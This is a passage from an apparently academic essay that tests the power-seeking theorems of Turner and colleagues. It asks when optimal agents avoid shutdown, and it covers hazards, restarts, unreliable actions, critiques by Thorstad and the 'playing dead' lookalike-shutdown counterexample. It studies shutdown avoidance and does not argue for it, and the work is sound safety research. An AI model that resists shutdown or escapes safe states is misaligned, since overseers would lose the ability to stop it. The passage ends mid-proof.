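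Then, for most reward functions, $D$ contains an optimal RSD at least as often as $D'$ does. If $D$ has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse statement fails.

The POWER result has no equivalent of the second condition, because it compares two maxima directly. In Theorem 6.13, $D$ and $D'$ also compete with everything else the agent could do. Suppose one action leads to terminal state $x$, another leads to terminal state $y$, and a third tosses a fair coin between $y$ and a further terminal state $z$. The set $\{\mathbf{e}_y\}$ is a copy of $\{\mathbf{e}_x\}$, so we might expect $y$ to be optimal as often as $x$. But the coin toss overlaps with $y$. With rewards of 10, 6 and 0, the six assignments give:

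| Reward of $x$ | Reward of $y$ | Reward of $z$ | Value of the coin toss | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | $x$ |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | $x$ |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | $y$ |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 | $x$ |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | $y$ |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 | coin toss |

So $x$ is optimal three times and $y$ only twice. Swapping the rewards of $x$ and $y$ turns the fourth assignment, where $x$ is optimal, into the last one. The swap also raises the value of the coin toss, so the coin toss is optimal there instead of $y$.

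The proof uses the second condition only to ensure that the swap leaves the remaining options unchanged, so the conclusion can hold even when the supports overlap. With the faulty doorway, settling in A and settling in B both overlap with shutdown, but swapping A and B doesn't change $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$. The two rooms are therefore optimal for equally many permutations of the rewards.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle. If the agent can choose $\mathbf{e}_x$ or $\mathbf{e}_y$ from $s$, where $x$ and $y$ are different 1-cycles, then for most reward functions, some RSD other than $\mathbf{e}_x$ is optimal at least as often as $\mathbf{e}_x$. If a third 1-cycle is available in the same way, the reverse statement fails. The theorem's second condition holds automatically because the comparison covers every RSD.

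For $\mathbf{e}_y$ to be an RSD from $s$, some policy must spend all of its long-run time in $y$. The agent must therefore be able to reach $y$ and then stay there, both with probability 1. Such an RSD is always non-dominated, because it is the only optimal RSD for the reward function that is 1 in $y$ and 0 elsewhere.

If a doorway sometimes jams and the robot has to try again, the robot is only delayed, so the corollary still applies. But if one attempt in a million hits the off-switch, $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ are not available from the start and the corollary doesn't apply. Its conclusion is still true in this environment because the fault never changes which action is best. The corollary's condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary.

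### Avoiding shutdown, and the case of Pac-Man

The corollary concerns where the agent settles, not which states it visits. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the center of a room. For most reward functions, it is optimal not to stay there forever, but the robot may still cross that spot. The agent can't leave a terminal state, so an average-optimal policy that settles elsewhere must avoid the terminal state entirely.

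A similar argument covers some choices between actions. If two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

The main example is a version of Pac-Man that keeps the game's dynamics but not its score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final screen. In the example position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions give access to thousands of RSDs. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the terminal state on the left. Going left leads only to that state, so they tend not to go left. The player may still die later, because a death with a different final screen counts as a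 different terminal state.

This argument requires at least one other end state that the player can reach with probability 1. If the ghosts follow fixed rules, each policy produces exactly one game, so every final screen the player can reach qualifies. If the ghosts move at random, the same policy produces different final screens on different runs, and there may be no second screen the player can guarantee.

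In that case, the conclusion can fail. Suppose going left means immediate death and leads to screen $x$, while going right leads to screen $y$ or $z$ with equal probability. As in the earlier choice between a certain end state and a coin toss, immediate death is optimal under four of the six assignments of the rewards 10, 9 and 0. It is optimal less often when the player has more options. If the player can choose among three coin tosses, each between its own pair of screens, immediate death is optimal with probability 0.325 under uniform rewards, compared with 0.25 for three guaranteed screens. Turner and Tadepalli avoid the problem in their version by assuming that the player can reach each of three outcomes with probability 1.

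The conclusion also depends on how the model represents shutdown. According to Thorstad, the argument relies on the fact that many decision problems represent shutdown as a 1-cycle, which only a very particular reward function favors. Two realistic changes to the model, making shutdown eventually unavoidable and making it reversible, greatly affect the conclusion.

### When the agent cannot avoid shutdown forever

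Suppose that in every living state, the agent has a fixed nonzero chance per step of entering a permanent shutdown state $\varnothing$ whatever it does, for example because its parts wear out. However small that chance is, the agent eventually shuts down with probability 1, so every policy has the same RSD, $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$.

All the results for $\gamma = 1$ then become vacuous. The corollary requires two different 1-cycles that the agent can settle in, but there is only one. Every state has the same POWER, namely the expected reward of $\varnothing$. Every policy is average-optimal, including one that shuts down immediately.

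Below $\gamma = 1$, the agent's choices still matter. Suppose the agent can shut down immediately or pick one of $n$ living states to stay in, and each living state has a chance $h$ per step of dropping it into $\varnothing$. If it picks a living state, the share of its discounted time from then on that it spends there is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.01$, $\lambda$ is about 0.50. Choosing living state $i$ is worth $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_\varnothing$ per step, while immediate shutdown is worth $r_\varnothing$. The difference is

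$$\lambda\,(r_i - r_\varnothing).$$

The hazard shrinks this difference but never changes its sign. Shutdown is strictly better only if $\varnothing$ has a higher reward than every living state. When the $n+1$ rewards are all different, this holds for exactly $1/(n+1)$ of their permutations, the same fraction as without the hazard. With three living states, that is one in four. The fraction stays the same even if some living states are more dangerous than others, because each state has its own $\lambda$ and every $\lambda$ is positive.

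However, the hazard reduces how much the agent gains by avoiding shutdown. With three living states and uniform rewards, it lowers the POWER of the state where the agent chooses from 0.80 to about 0.65. This matters if the agent must give up reward to stay alive. Suppose it must give up the equivalent of ten steps of maximum reward, which is 0.1 on the per-step scale at $\gamma = 0.99$. Shutdown then becomes optimal with probability 0.35 without the hazard and 0.45 with it. Counting the reward functions that favor survival doesn't measure how strongly they favor it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises the related objection that any argument from instrumental convergence to serious difficulty in shutting agents down must specify how agents balance self-preservation against conflicting goals.

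The fraction $1/(n+1)$ also depends on accidents and deliberate shutdown leading to the same state. Suppose instead that pressing the switch puts the agent in safe storage, while an accident leaves it in a separate terminal state, as a wreck. At $\gamma = 1$ the agent then has two possible RSDs, all its time in storage or all its time as a wreck, and the number of living states is irrelevant. With independent and identically distributed rewards, pressing the switch is average-optimal with probability 1/2. With three living states, uniform rewards, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.01$, it is optimal with probability 0.37, compared with 0.25 when there is no hazard. The hazard therefore makes shutdown more likely to be optimal in this model, although it had no such effect when accidents and shutdown led to the same state.

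### When shutdown is sometimes reversed

Now suppose there is no hazard, but someone restarts the agent with probability $q$ at each step after it shuts down. While running, the agent can stay where it is, move to any other living state or press the off-switch. It can then reach any state from any other with probability 1.

At $\gamma = 1$, they all have equal POWER, as rooms A and B do, because waiting for a restart doesn't change the long-run average. Shutdown is no longer a 1-cycle, so the corollary doesn't apply to it. An agent whose reward is highest in $\varnothing$ can't stay there, though it can press the switch again after each restart.

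Below $\gamma = 1$, the wait matters. The expected share of discounted time before the first restart is

$$\mu = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-q)},$$

which is the hazard formula with $q$ in place of $h$. Being in $\varnothing$ is then worth $\mu r_\varnothing + (1-\mu)v$ per step, where $v$ is the normalised value of the state in which the agent restarts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, shutdown fixes 91% of this value if the restart chance is 0.001 per step, but only 9% if the chance is 0.1.

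For instance, suppose the agent's best living state gives a reward of 0.9, $\varnothing$ gives 0.4, and the agent restarts in its best state. A single shutdown lowers the agent's return by about 0.455 on the per-step scale with the rare restart and about 0.046 with the frequent one. Avoiding the switch is optimal in both cases, and for every reward function that gives some living state more reward than $\varnothing$. But with frequent restarts, a modest penalty for resisting would change the decision.

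### Patience and the rate of random events

The hazard and the restart have opposite effects on the agent but follow the same formula, so one table covers both. The table gives the expected share of discounted time before the hazard or restart occurs.

| Discount rate | Chance 0.001 per step | Chance 0.01 per step | Chance 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
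| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| $\gamma = 0.9999$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The entries are nearly constant along the diagonals because, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the share is approximately $1/(1 + h/(1-\gamma))$, which depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $1-\gamma$. If we hold $\gamma$ fixed and make the hazard rarer, the share approaches 1, as if there were no hazard. But it approaches 0 if we hold the hazard fixed and let $\gamma$ approach 1, as if the agent were shut down immediately. It is therefore misleading to call a random event negligible without naming a discount rate.

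Any physical agent has some chance of failing permanently, and the results at exactly $\gamma = 1$ are vacuous in a model that includes this chance. They are still a useful approximation when the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is much longer than the time it needs to reach its preferred end state but much shorter than the expected time to an unavoidable failure. For example, with $\gamma = 0.999$, taking ten steps to reach the end state uses about 1% of the agent's discounted time, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step removes only about 0.1% of it.

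Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in $\gamma$, including at $\gamma = 1$. So if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma = 1$ under a given reward distribution, the same is true at all discount rates close enough to 1. A tie at $\gamma = 1$ need not hold at nearby discount rates. In the hazard example, all states tie at $\gamma = 1$ but not at any discount rate just below it.

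"Close enough" to 1 may mean very close. The proof bounds how fast POWER changes with $\gamma$, but the bound depends on the environment and the proof gives no explicit value for it. POWER is continuous in $\gamma$, but its value at $\gamma = 1$ can be a poor guide to its value at 0.99. In the example with three living states and a hazard of 0.0001 per step, the POWER of the state where the agent chooses is about 0.80 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 0.50 at $\gamma = 1$.

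Continuity of POWER doesn't determine which actions are optimal. If a reward function has a uniquely best RSD, every policy that is optimal at a discount rate close enough to 1 has that RSD. How close is enough depends on the reward function, and no discount rate below 1 is close enough for all of them. With a working doorway and rewards of 0.6 in $\varnothing$, 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, entering becomes optimal when $\gamma$ exceeds $4/7$. If the reward in B is only 0.61, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.976.

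When RSDs tie, average optimality can differ from optimality near $\gamma = 1$. In the hazard example, pressing the switch is always average-optimal, but a policy that is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1 presses it only if $\varnothing$ has at least as high a reward as every living state. The two differ because rewards from the expected $1/h$ steps of life add to the total reward but don't affect an infinite average. Turner and colleagues leave the general connection between average optimality and optimality near $\gamma = 1$ to future work.

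*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* gives a result that holds below $\gamma = 1$. It defines a recurrent state as one to which some policy returns with probability 1. The agent doesn't have to be able to stay there, so a recurrent state need not be a 1-cycle. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the expected discounted number of visits to such a state grows without limit. If the agent can reach the state with probability 1 and some reward function makes shutdown optimal, then a permutation of that reward function makes shutdown no longer optimal above a threshold discount rate that depends on the recurrent state. This result also doesn't apply when there is an unavoidable hazard of permanent shutdown, because no living state is then recurrent.

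Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that when $\gamma$ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. That step doesn't follow from continuity, which extends a comparison of POWER to nearby discount rates and has no bearing on what happens to other agents.

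### How large the majority is

The results so far guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favors the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli strengthen this guarantee when there are several copies of the smaller set. In the toy environment that Turner and colleagues use throughout their paper, the agent can settle in $\varnothing$ or in any of three other 1-cycles. The original corollary implies that avoiding $\varnothing$ is average-optimal for at least half of the permutations of every reward function, and the new bound raises this to three-quarters.

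The proof again uses swaps. If a reward function makes $\varnothing$ strictly best, swapping $\varnothing$'s reward with that of each of the other three 1-cycles in turn gives three different reward functions that make $\varnothing$ strictly worse than some alternative. Different starting reward functions never produce the same result, so at least three times as many permutations make $\varnothing$ strictly worse than some alternative as make it strictly best. With $n$ copies, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the permutations favor avoiding $\varnothing$, counting ties as favoring avoidance.

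The definition of $n$ copies requires more than $n$ separate relabellings, because each relabelling must swap the smaller set with its own copy and leave all the other copies unchanged. This is easy for individual 1-cycles, since each swap involves only two states. The bound also covers groups of 1-cycles. If two 1-cycles represent shutdown and six don't, the six contain three copies of the pair, and the fraction is again three-quarters. If two represent shutdown and three don't, there is only one full copy, so the proven bound is one-half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a ratio of three to two, which would raise the bound to three-fifths.

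They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. Their bound gives that figure only if the player can reach each of about a million other end states with certainty. Turner's thesis summarizes the result as showing that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the power at stake. With random transitions, extra end states strengthen the bound against a guaranteed shutdown only if the agent can reach each of them with certainty.

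Random transitions can satisfy the copy condition in two ways. Delays, and failed attempts that the agent can repeat, don't change the RSDs or the bound. The copies can also include random outcomes if their probabilities match exactly. Suppose the robot can choose among four rooms, and each attempt to enter a room ends in shutdown one time in ten. Swapping two rooms then exchanges their RSDs and leaves the other two unchanged. So for at least three-quarters of the permutations of any reward function, choosing something other than a given room is average-optimal. But none of these RSDs is a copy of the RSD for certain shutdown, because each divides the robot's expected time between two states. The theorem therefore gives no bound on how often pressing the shutdown switch is optimal, although direct calculation shows that pressing it is strictly best for only one-fifth of the permutations when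 all five rewards are different.

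## How unreliable actions break the symmetry

In the discussion section of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of RSDs that are only "almost similar" to future work. The requirement fails even in a simple environment where the only randomness is that the agent sometimes misses what it aims at. In that environment, the theorem's conclusion is true for some goals and false for others.

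### Why a copy needs exactly equal probabilities

Relabelling states reorders a vector's entries without changing their values, so one RSD can be a copy of another only if both contain exactly the same numbers. When transitions are deterministic, a policy that ends up in a cycle of $k$ states spends $1/k$ of its time in each, so two RSDs contain the same numbers whenever their cycles have the same length.

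With random transitions, an entry can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a blue door leads to one terminal state with probability 0.75 and to another with probability 0.25, while a red door leads to two other terminal states with probabilities 0.76 and 0.24. The probabilities are nearly the same, but no relabelling of the states makes them match, so Theorem 6.13 can't be used to compare the doors.

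Now let the probabilities be $p$ and $1-p$ behind the blue door, and $q$ and $1-q$ behind the red one. The doors match only if $q = p$ or $q = 1-p$. If $p$ and $q$ are independent draws from continuous distributions, the probability that $q$ equals either value is zero. Even with a million red doors, each with its own independent probability, the chance that any of them matches is still zero. In a deterministic environment, by contrast, each additional end state is another possible match.

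When $\gamma < 1$, the match must be even stricter, because visits to states along the way also count. Suppose the agent gets stuck in one corridor with probability 0.5 per step and in another with probability 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted number of visits is $1/(1-0.45) \approx 1.82$ for the first corridor and $1/(1-0.36) \approx 1.56$ for the second, so routes through the two corridors don't match. At $\gamma = 1$, the delay doesn't matter and the corridors are interchangeable.

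Exact matches are less rare in practice than this suggests, because probabilities in a real environment are seldom independent draws. Turner and colleagues argue that many reinforcement learning environments are spatially regular. If a robot can navigate three similar rooms deterministically, we can describe its position by a room number and a position within the room, and its RSDs divide into three similar subsets. The probabilities still match even if the robot's wheels sometimes slip, provided they slip equally often in every room and a slip never carries the robot out of the room. A carpet that raises the slip rate in one room from 2% to 3% would destroy the match. "Irregular" is an accurate description of that difference between rooms, but not of the difference between the rooms and shutdown.

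### An agent that sometimes misses

Suppose an agent can press an off-switch, which always leads to the terminal state $\varnothing$, or go to a hub. From the hub it can aim at any of $n$ other terminal states, where it keeps running. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it reaches its target. Otherwise it lands in one of the $n$ states at random, possibly the target. With $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent has a 91% chance of reaching the state it aims at and a 1% chance of reaching each of the other nine.

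Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the vector with $1/n$ in the entry for each of these $n$ living end states. The RSD for aiming at state $i$ is then

$$\mathbf{d}_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{e}_i + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The RSD for shutdown is $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$, which has a single entry equal to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is positive and $n$ is at least 2, no living option has an entry equal to 1, so the living options contain no copy of shutdown, even if the agent misses only once in a billion attempts. Theorem 6.13, the corollary about 1-cycles, and the corresponding result about POWER therefore don't apply.

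The randomness in this example affects all living end states in the same way, so we can swap any two of them without changing the environment. This symmetry doesn't extend to shutdown, the comparison that matters most for AI safety, because every living option involves some uncertainty whereas shutdown involves none.

If the switch were as unreliable as the other actions, the symmetry would return. Suppose the agent chooses directly among all $n+1$ end states, including $\varnothing$, and every miss lands in one of the $n+1$ at random. Swapping $\varnothing$ with a living end state then exchanges their RSDs and leaves the others unchanged. For every $\varepsilon$ below 1, the agent should aim at the state with the highest reward. When the rewards are all different, that state is $\varnothing$ in $1/(n+1)$ of their permutations. But people design off-switches to work every time, so unequal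 reliability seems the more realistic assumption.

With a reliable switch, let $M$ be the highest reward among the living end states and $\bar r$ their average reward. At $\gamma = 1$, the best living option is worth $(1-\varepsilon)M + \varepsilon \bar r$, so shutdown is strictly better when

$$r_\varnothing > (1-\varepsilon)M + \varepsilon \bar r.$$

If the agent never misses, it chooses $\varnothing$ only when $\varnothing$ has a higher reward than every living end state. Misses lower this threshold towards the average reward of the living end states, because a miss leads to some other living end state, which may be much worse than $\varnothing$. Accidents in the earlier hazard example did not lower the threshold because they led to $\varnothing$ itself.

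### Avoiding one bad outcome and seeking one good one

Let $n = 10$, and give one state a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of 1. There are 13 states, counting the start and the hub, so this reward function has 13 permutations, one for each state that can have the 0.

- If $\varnothing$ has the 0, shutdown is worth 0 and going to the hub is worth 1. Survival is strictly better under this one permutation.
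- If a living end state has the 0, shutdown is worth 1. The best living option is worth only $1 - \varepsilon/10$, because one miss in ten lands in the bad state. Shutdown is strictly better under these ten permutations.
- If the start or the hub has the 0, every end state is worth 1 and the two choices tie.

So ten permutations strictly favor shutdown and one strictly favors survival. The claim that survival is optimal for most reward functions has to hold in every orbit, so this orbit is a counterexample.

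With $\varepsilon = 0$, those ten permutations are ties because the agent can aim at one of the nine good living end states. Any positive slip probability breaks all ten ties in favor of shutdown.

If we instead give one state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, the ratio reverses. Shutdown is strictly better only when $\varnothing$ has the reward of 1. When a living end state has it, shutdown is worth 0 and aiming at that state is worth $1 - 0.9\varepsilon$. Survival is strictly better under ten permutations and shutdown under one. So it is also false that shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

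The two orbits differ because a guarantee about where the agent ends up is useful for avoiding a bad outcome but not for finding a good one. If a robot gets a reward of 1 unless it ends up at the bottom of a staircase, being switched off anywhere else guarantees the full reward, and going to the hub can only put that at risk. A robot that gets a reward only at its charging dock gains nothing from being switched off unless that leaves it at the dock. Otherwise, any chance of reaching the dock is better than none, so it should go to the hub and accept the risk of a miss.

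Between these extremes, the count depends on how many end states are good. Suppose $k$ of the eleven end states are good (reward 1) and the rest are bad (reward 0), with $k$ between 1 and 10. If $\varnothing$ is good, some living end state is bad, so shutdown is strictly better. If $\varnothing$ is bad, some living end state is good, so survival is strictly better. Shutdown is therefore better for most permutations of these rewards when at least six of the eleven end states are good. The formal definition also permutes the rewards of the start and the hub, which raises the threshold to seven good states out of thirteen. These counts are the same for any positive $\varepsilon$.

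The counterexample doesn't depend on exact ties. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and the other twelve have different rewards between 0.999 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, if the 0 falls on a living end state, the best living option is worth at most 0.99, so shutdown is still better. But the high rewards have to be close together. If an orbit has a single highest reward clearly above the rest, a small enough slip probability doesn't change its count from the one with perfect aim.

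The counts also leave out the size of the reward difference. In the orbit with one bad state, ten permutations favor shutdown, and under each of them the agent gains only $\varepsilon/10$ per step by shutting down, which is 0.001 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Under the eleventh, it gains 1 per step by surviving. Averaged over all eleven permutations, going to the hub is worth $1 - \varepsilon/11$ and shutdown is worth $10/11$. Going to the hub is therefore better on average for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, even though it is worse under ten of the eleven permutations. This is the difference described earlier between optimality probability and POWER, which Turner and colleagues liken to the difference between a median and a mean.

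### What survives on average

The picture is more favorable to the theorems if we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A uniform draw exceeds a number $v$ in that range with probability $1-v$. The probability that shutdown is optimal is therefore 1 minus the expected value of the best living option. Since $M$ has expectation $n/(n+1)$ and $\bar r$ has expectation $1/2$, this probability is

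$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{1}{n+1} + \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}.$$

The table gives the results for ten living end states. The last two columns count only permutations that strictly favor one side.

| Slip probability | Probability that shutdown is optimal (uniform rewards) | POWER of the hub at $\gamma = 1$ (uniform rewards) | Shutdown against survival, one good state | Shutdown against survival, one bad state |
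|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0.91 | 1 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 0.87 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 29.5% | 0.70 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |

When the agent's aim is perfect ($\varepsilon = 0$), survival is optimal with probability 10/11, as in the deterministic example with eleven end states. As $\varepsilon$ rises, this probability falls steadily to one half. When $\varepsilon = 1$, aiming has no effect, so going to the hub leads to a random end state.

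We can also write the formula as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{n+1} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1}{2},$$

a weighted average of the results for an agent with full control and an agent with none. However many end states we add, the probability that shutdown is optimal never falls below $\varepsilon/2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 13.2% with ten living end states, 5.9% with a hundred and 5.1% with a thousand. Turner and colleagues expected more complex environments to have more pronounced power-seeking incentives. In this model, extra end states do strengthen the incentive under uniform rewards, but only up to a limit set by how reliably the agent can choose among them. In the orbit with one bad state, extra end states have the opposite effect. With a thousand living end states, a thousand permutations favor shutdown for each one that favors survival.

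Survival is optimal at least half the time, whatever the slip probability, if rewards are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric about its mean, such as a uniform or normal distribution. The best living option is always worth at least $\bar r$, so shutdown can be strictly better only if $r_\varnothing > \bar r$. The difference $r_\varnothing - \bar r$ is symmetric about zero, so $r_\varnothing$ exceeds $\bar r$ at most half the time.

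Skewed distributions can break this. Suppose each state independently has a reward of 1 (good) with probability 0.9 and a reward of 0 (bad) otherwise. Shutdown is strictly better when $\varnothing$ is good and at least one of the ten living end states is bad, which has probability $0.9 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 0.59$. Survival is strictly better with a probability of only about 0.10, and the rest are ties. These probabilities are the same for every positive slip probability. This distribution is the only member of its orbit, so the whole orbit favors shutdown.

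For any distribution with independent and identically distributed rewards, the hub's POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is still never below that of $\varnothing$, because the expected value of $M$ is at least the mean reward and the expected value of $\bar r$ equals the mean reward. Under the skewed distribution, going to the hub seeks more POWER but is usually not the better choice.

None of these results settles the others. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to this example at any positive slip probability, but that is no evidence that its conclusion is false. Under uniform rewards, the conclusion is true, often by a wide margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, survival is still optimal with probability 0.87. But a result for one distribution can't replace a claim about every orbit, and in the orbit with one bad state the conclusion is false by ten to one. Bounding the error in the conclusion when the symmetry is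 only approximate requires a different argument.

### Why the choice of goals matters again

The orbit method was meant to avoid needing a prior over goals. Where the theorems apply, every orbit favors survival or splits evenly, so we don't need to know which orbit an agent's goal belongs to. Only the equal weights within an orbit remain open to question, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

Once actions are unreliable, we also need to know how likely each orbit is. Suppose an agent's goal comes from the orbit with one bad end state with probability $w$, and from the orbit with one good end state with probability $1-w$. If we leave out ties and weight the permutations within each orbit equally, shutdown is optimal with probability $(1+9w)/11$, which is more than half exactly when $w$ is more than half. Whether shutdown is more likely than not to be optimal therefore depends entirely on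 what kinds of goals agents have, rather than on the environment's structure.

Many goals combine something to achieve with something to avoid. Suppose one end state is a success with a reward of 1, one is a disaster with a reward of $-L$, and the other nine have a reward of 0. If $\varnothing$ is one of the nine neutral states, aiming at the success is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon(1-L)}{10}.$$

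This is negative, and shutdown is better, when $L > 10/\varepsilon - 9$. The threshold is 91 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 991 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Among the assignments that place both the success and the disaster in end states, ten to one favor survival if $L$ is below the threshold, and ten to one favor shutdown if $L$ is above it. So which option the majority favors can depend on a single number in the reward function. In a deterministic environment, $L$ would not affect the count, because the agent would never enter the disaster state by accident.

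Turner and colleagues write in their discussion section that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when their conditions hold. Designers' efforts to specify good reward functions weaken that expectation, but Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage bad power-seeking. Their conditions don't hold in the slip example, so the initial expectation needs some other support before the difficulty of specification becomes relevant.

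### Whether permuted goals tell us about actual agents

Thorstad had already criticized results like these in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his 2026 paper, he illustrates his objection to counting permutations with the example of an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in a left-hand room, and 1 to each of two states in a right-hand room. This agent prefers to shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the new agent prefers the right-hand room. But the original agent still maximizes its own values, and the permuted version's existence doesn't affect what it does. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a relabelling that only swaps pairs.

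Thorstad then considers the most natural way to rescue the argument, which is to read the count of permutations as showing that an agent that prefers shutdown does so by luck. It could easily have had one of the many permuted goals that favor survival, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the permuted goals could easily have come about. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped he would rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favor a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that he would become a criminal. He thinks an advanced agent could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its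 moral learning and training data were imperfect.

Thorstad makes a similar point by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Adding Dreamland would then be an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, so the danger wouldn't be durable. One could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally and treat them much like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to its preferences, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting states.

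Both criticisms concern what follows from the theorems when they apply. In Thorstad's version of the model, every action has one certain result, so the slip example never comes up. He says that, as far as he knows, his simplifications don't affect his argument, and that seems right. He argues that a majority of permutations is weak evidence about a real agent. But his simplifications leave out a separate objection, which is that the majority may not exist, as the slip example shows. His own objection applies equally to the orbit with one bad state. If permuted goals are a poor guide to real agents, a ten-to-one majority for shutdown offers little reassurance.

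The best reply is that the count can measure how much training has to overcome, even if it doesn't predict the result. Suppose we know the environment but nothing about how training matches rewards to states. With uniform rewards and actions that never slip, the odds are ten to one against a goal that favors shutdown. Training has to overcome those odds if we want agents that accept being switched off, so the theorems give us a reason to ask for evidence that it does. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on facts about training, where Thorstad thinks the evidence favors him. Krakovna and Kramar's approach, which counts only permutations inside a chosen set of reward vectors, is a step towards supplying such facts. Odds of ten to one may also not be much for training to overcome, and unreliable actions reduce them, to about 2.4 to one at a slip probability of 0.5.

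Another possible reply appeals to fragility, the idea that a small error in specifying a goal could have serious results. Swapping rewards in the slip example shows that the agent's choice is sensitive to errors in its goal, but gives no reason to expect errors in one direction rather than the other. If shutdown is strictly better, swapping the reward of $\varnothing$ with the lowest reward among the living end states makes survival strictly better, at every slip probability. When $\varepsilon$ is positive and survival is strictly better, swapping the reward of $\varnothing$ with the highest living reward makes shutdown strictly better.

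Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction because we can't always rank an agent's options by power. For example, the hub has more POWER than the off-switch under uniform rewards for every slip probability below 1, but neither option has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward distributions. To predict which one an agent will choose, we need to know whether its goal is more like reaching the charging dock or staying off the stairs.

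## Approximate symmetry and more reliable control

Turner and colleagues left open whether "almost similar" sets of RSDs are enough for their conclusions, and the question doesn't seem to have a published answer. Turner and Tadepalli proved stronger bounds, but these still require exact copies.

The closest published result is in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024), which studies whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment also accepts it in a similar one. The paper represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ expected steps. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches one in at most $N+1$ expected steps, provided that no other state closely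 resembles a safe one.

Gunter and colleagues show with a counterexample that the proviso is necessary. The actions that used to lead to the shutdown state now lead to a lookalike, from which the agent has a tiny probability of escaping at each step. The two environments can be arbitrarily similar, yet nearly optimal policies in the second never reach a safe state. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". They also warn that "sufficiently similar" may mean extremely similar.

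Their theorem changes the environment while keeping one reward function fixed. The power-seeking theorems need a different argument because they permute the rewards in a fixed environment. One version of this argument is exact and requires no new assumptions about rewards.

### A copy inside the convex hull

The original condition for the POWER result at $\gamma = 1$ is that the RSDs available from $s$ include a relabelled version of every non-dominated RSD available from $s'$. We can weaken this to require only that each relabelled RSD is in the convex hull of the RSDs available from $s$, meaning that it is a weighted average of them.

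To see why, let $M(r)$ be the average reward of the best RSD available from $s$ under reward function $r$, and let $M'(r)$ be the same for $s'$. Let $\phi$ be the relabelling, which only swaps pairs of states, and let $\phi r$ be the reward function after the swaps. Relabelling an RSD and the rewards together doesn't change the RSD's value. The relabelled RSD is in the hull for $s$, and no weighted average is worth more than the best of the vectors it averages. Therefore

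$$M'(r) \leq M(\phi r) \quad\text{and}\quad M'(\phi r) \leq M(r).$$

The second inequality is the first one applied to $\phi r$, since swapping twice gives back $r$. Now suppose $r$ makes $s'$ strictly better, so $M'(r) > M(r)$. Then

$$M(\phi r) \geq M'(r) > M(r) \geq M'(\phi r),$$

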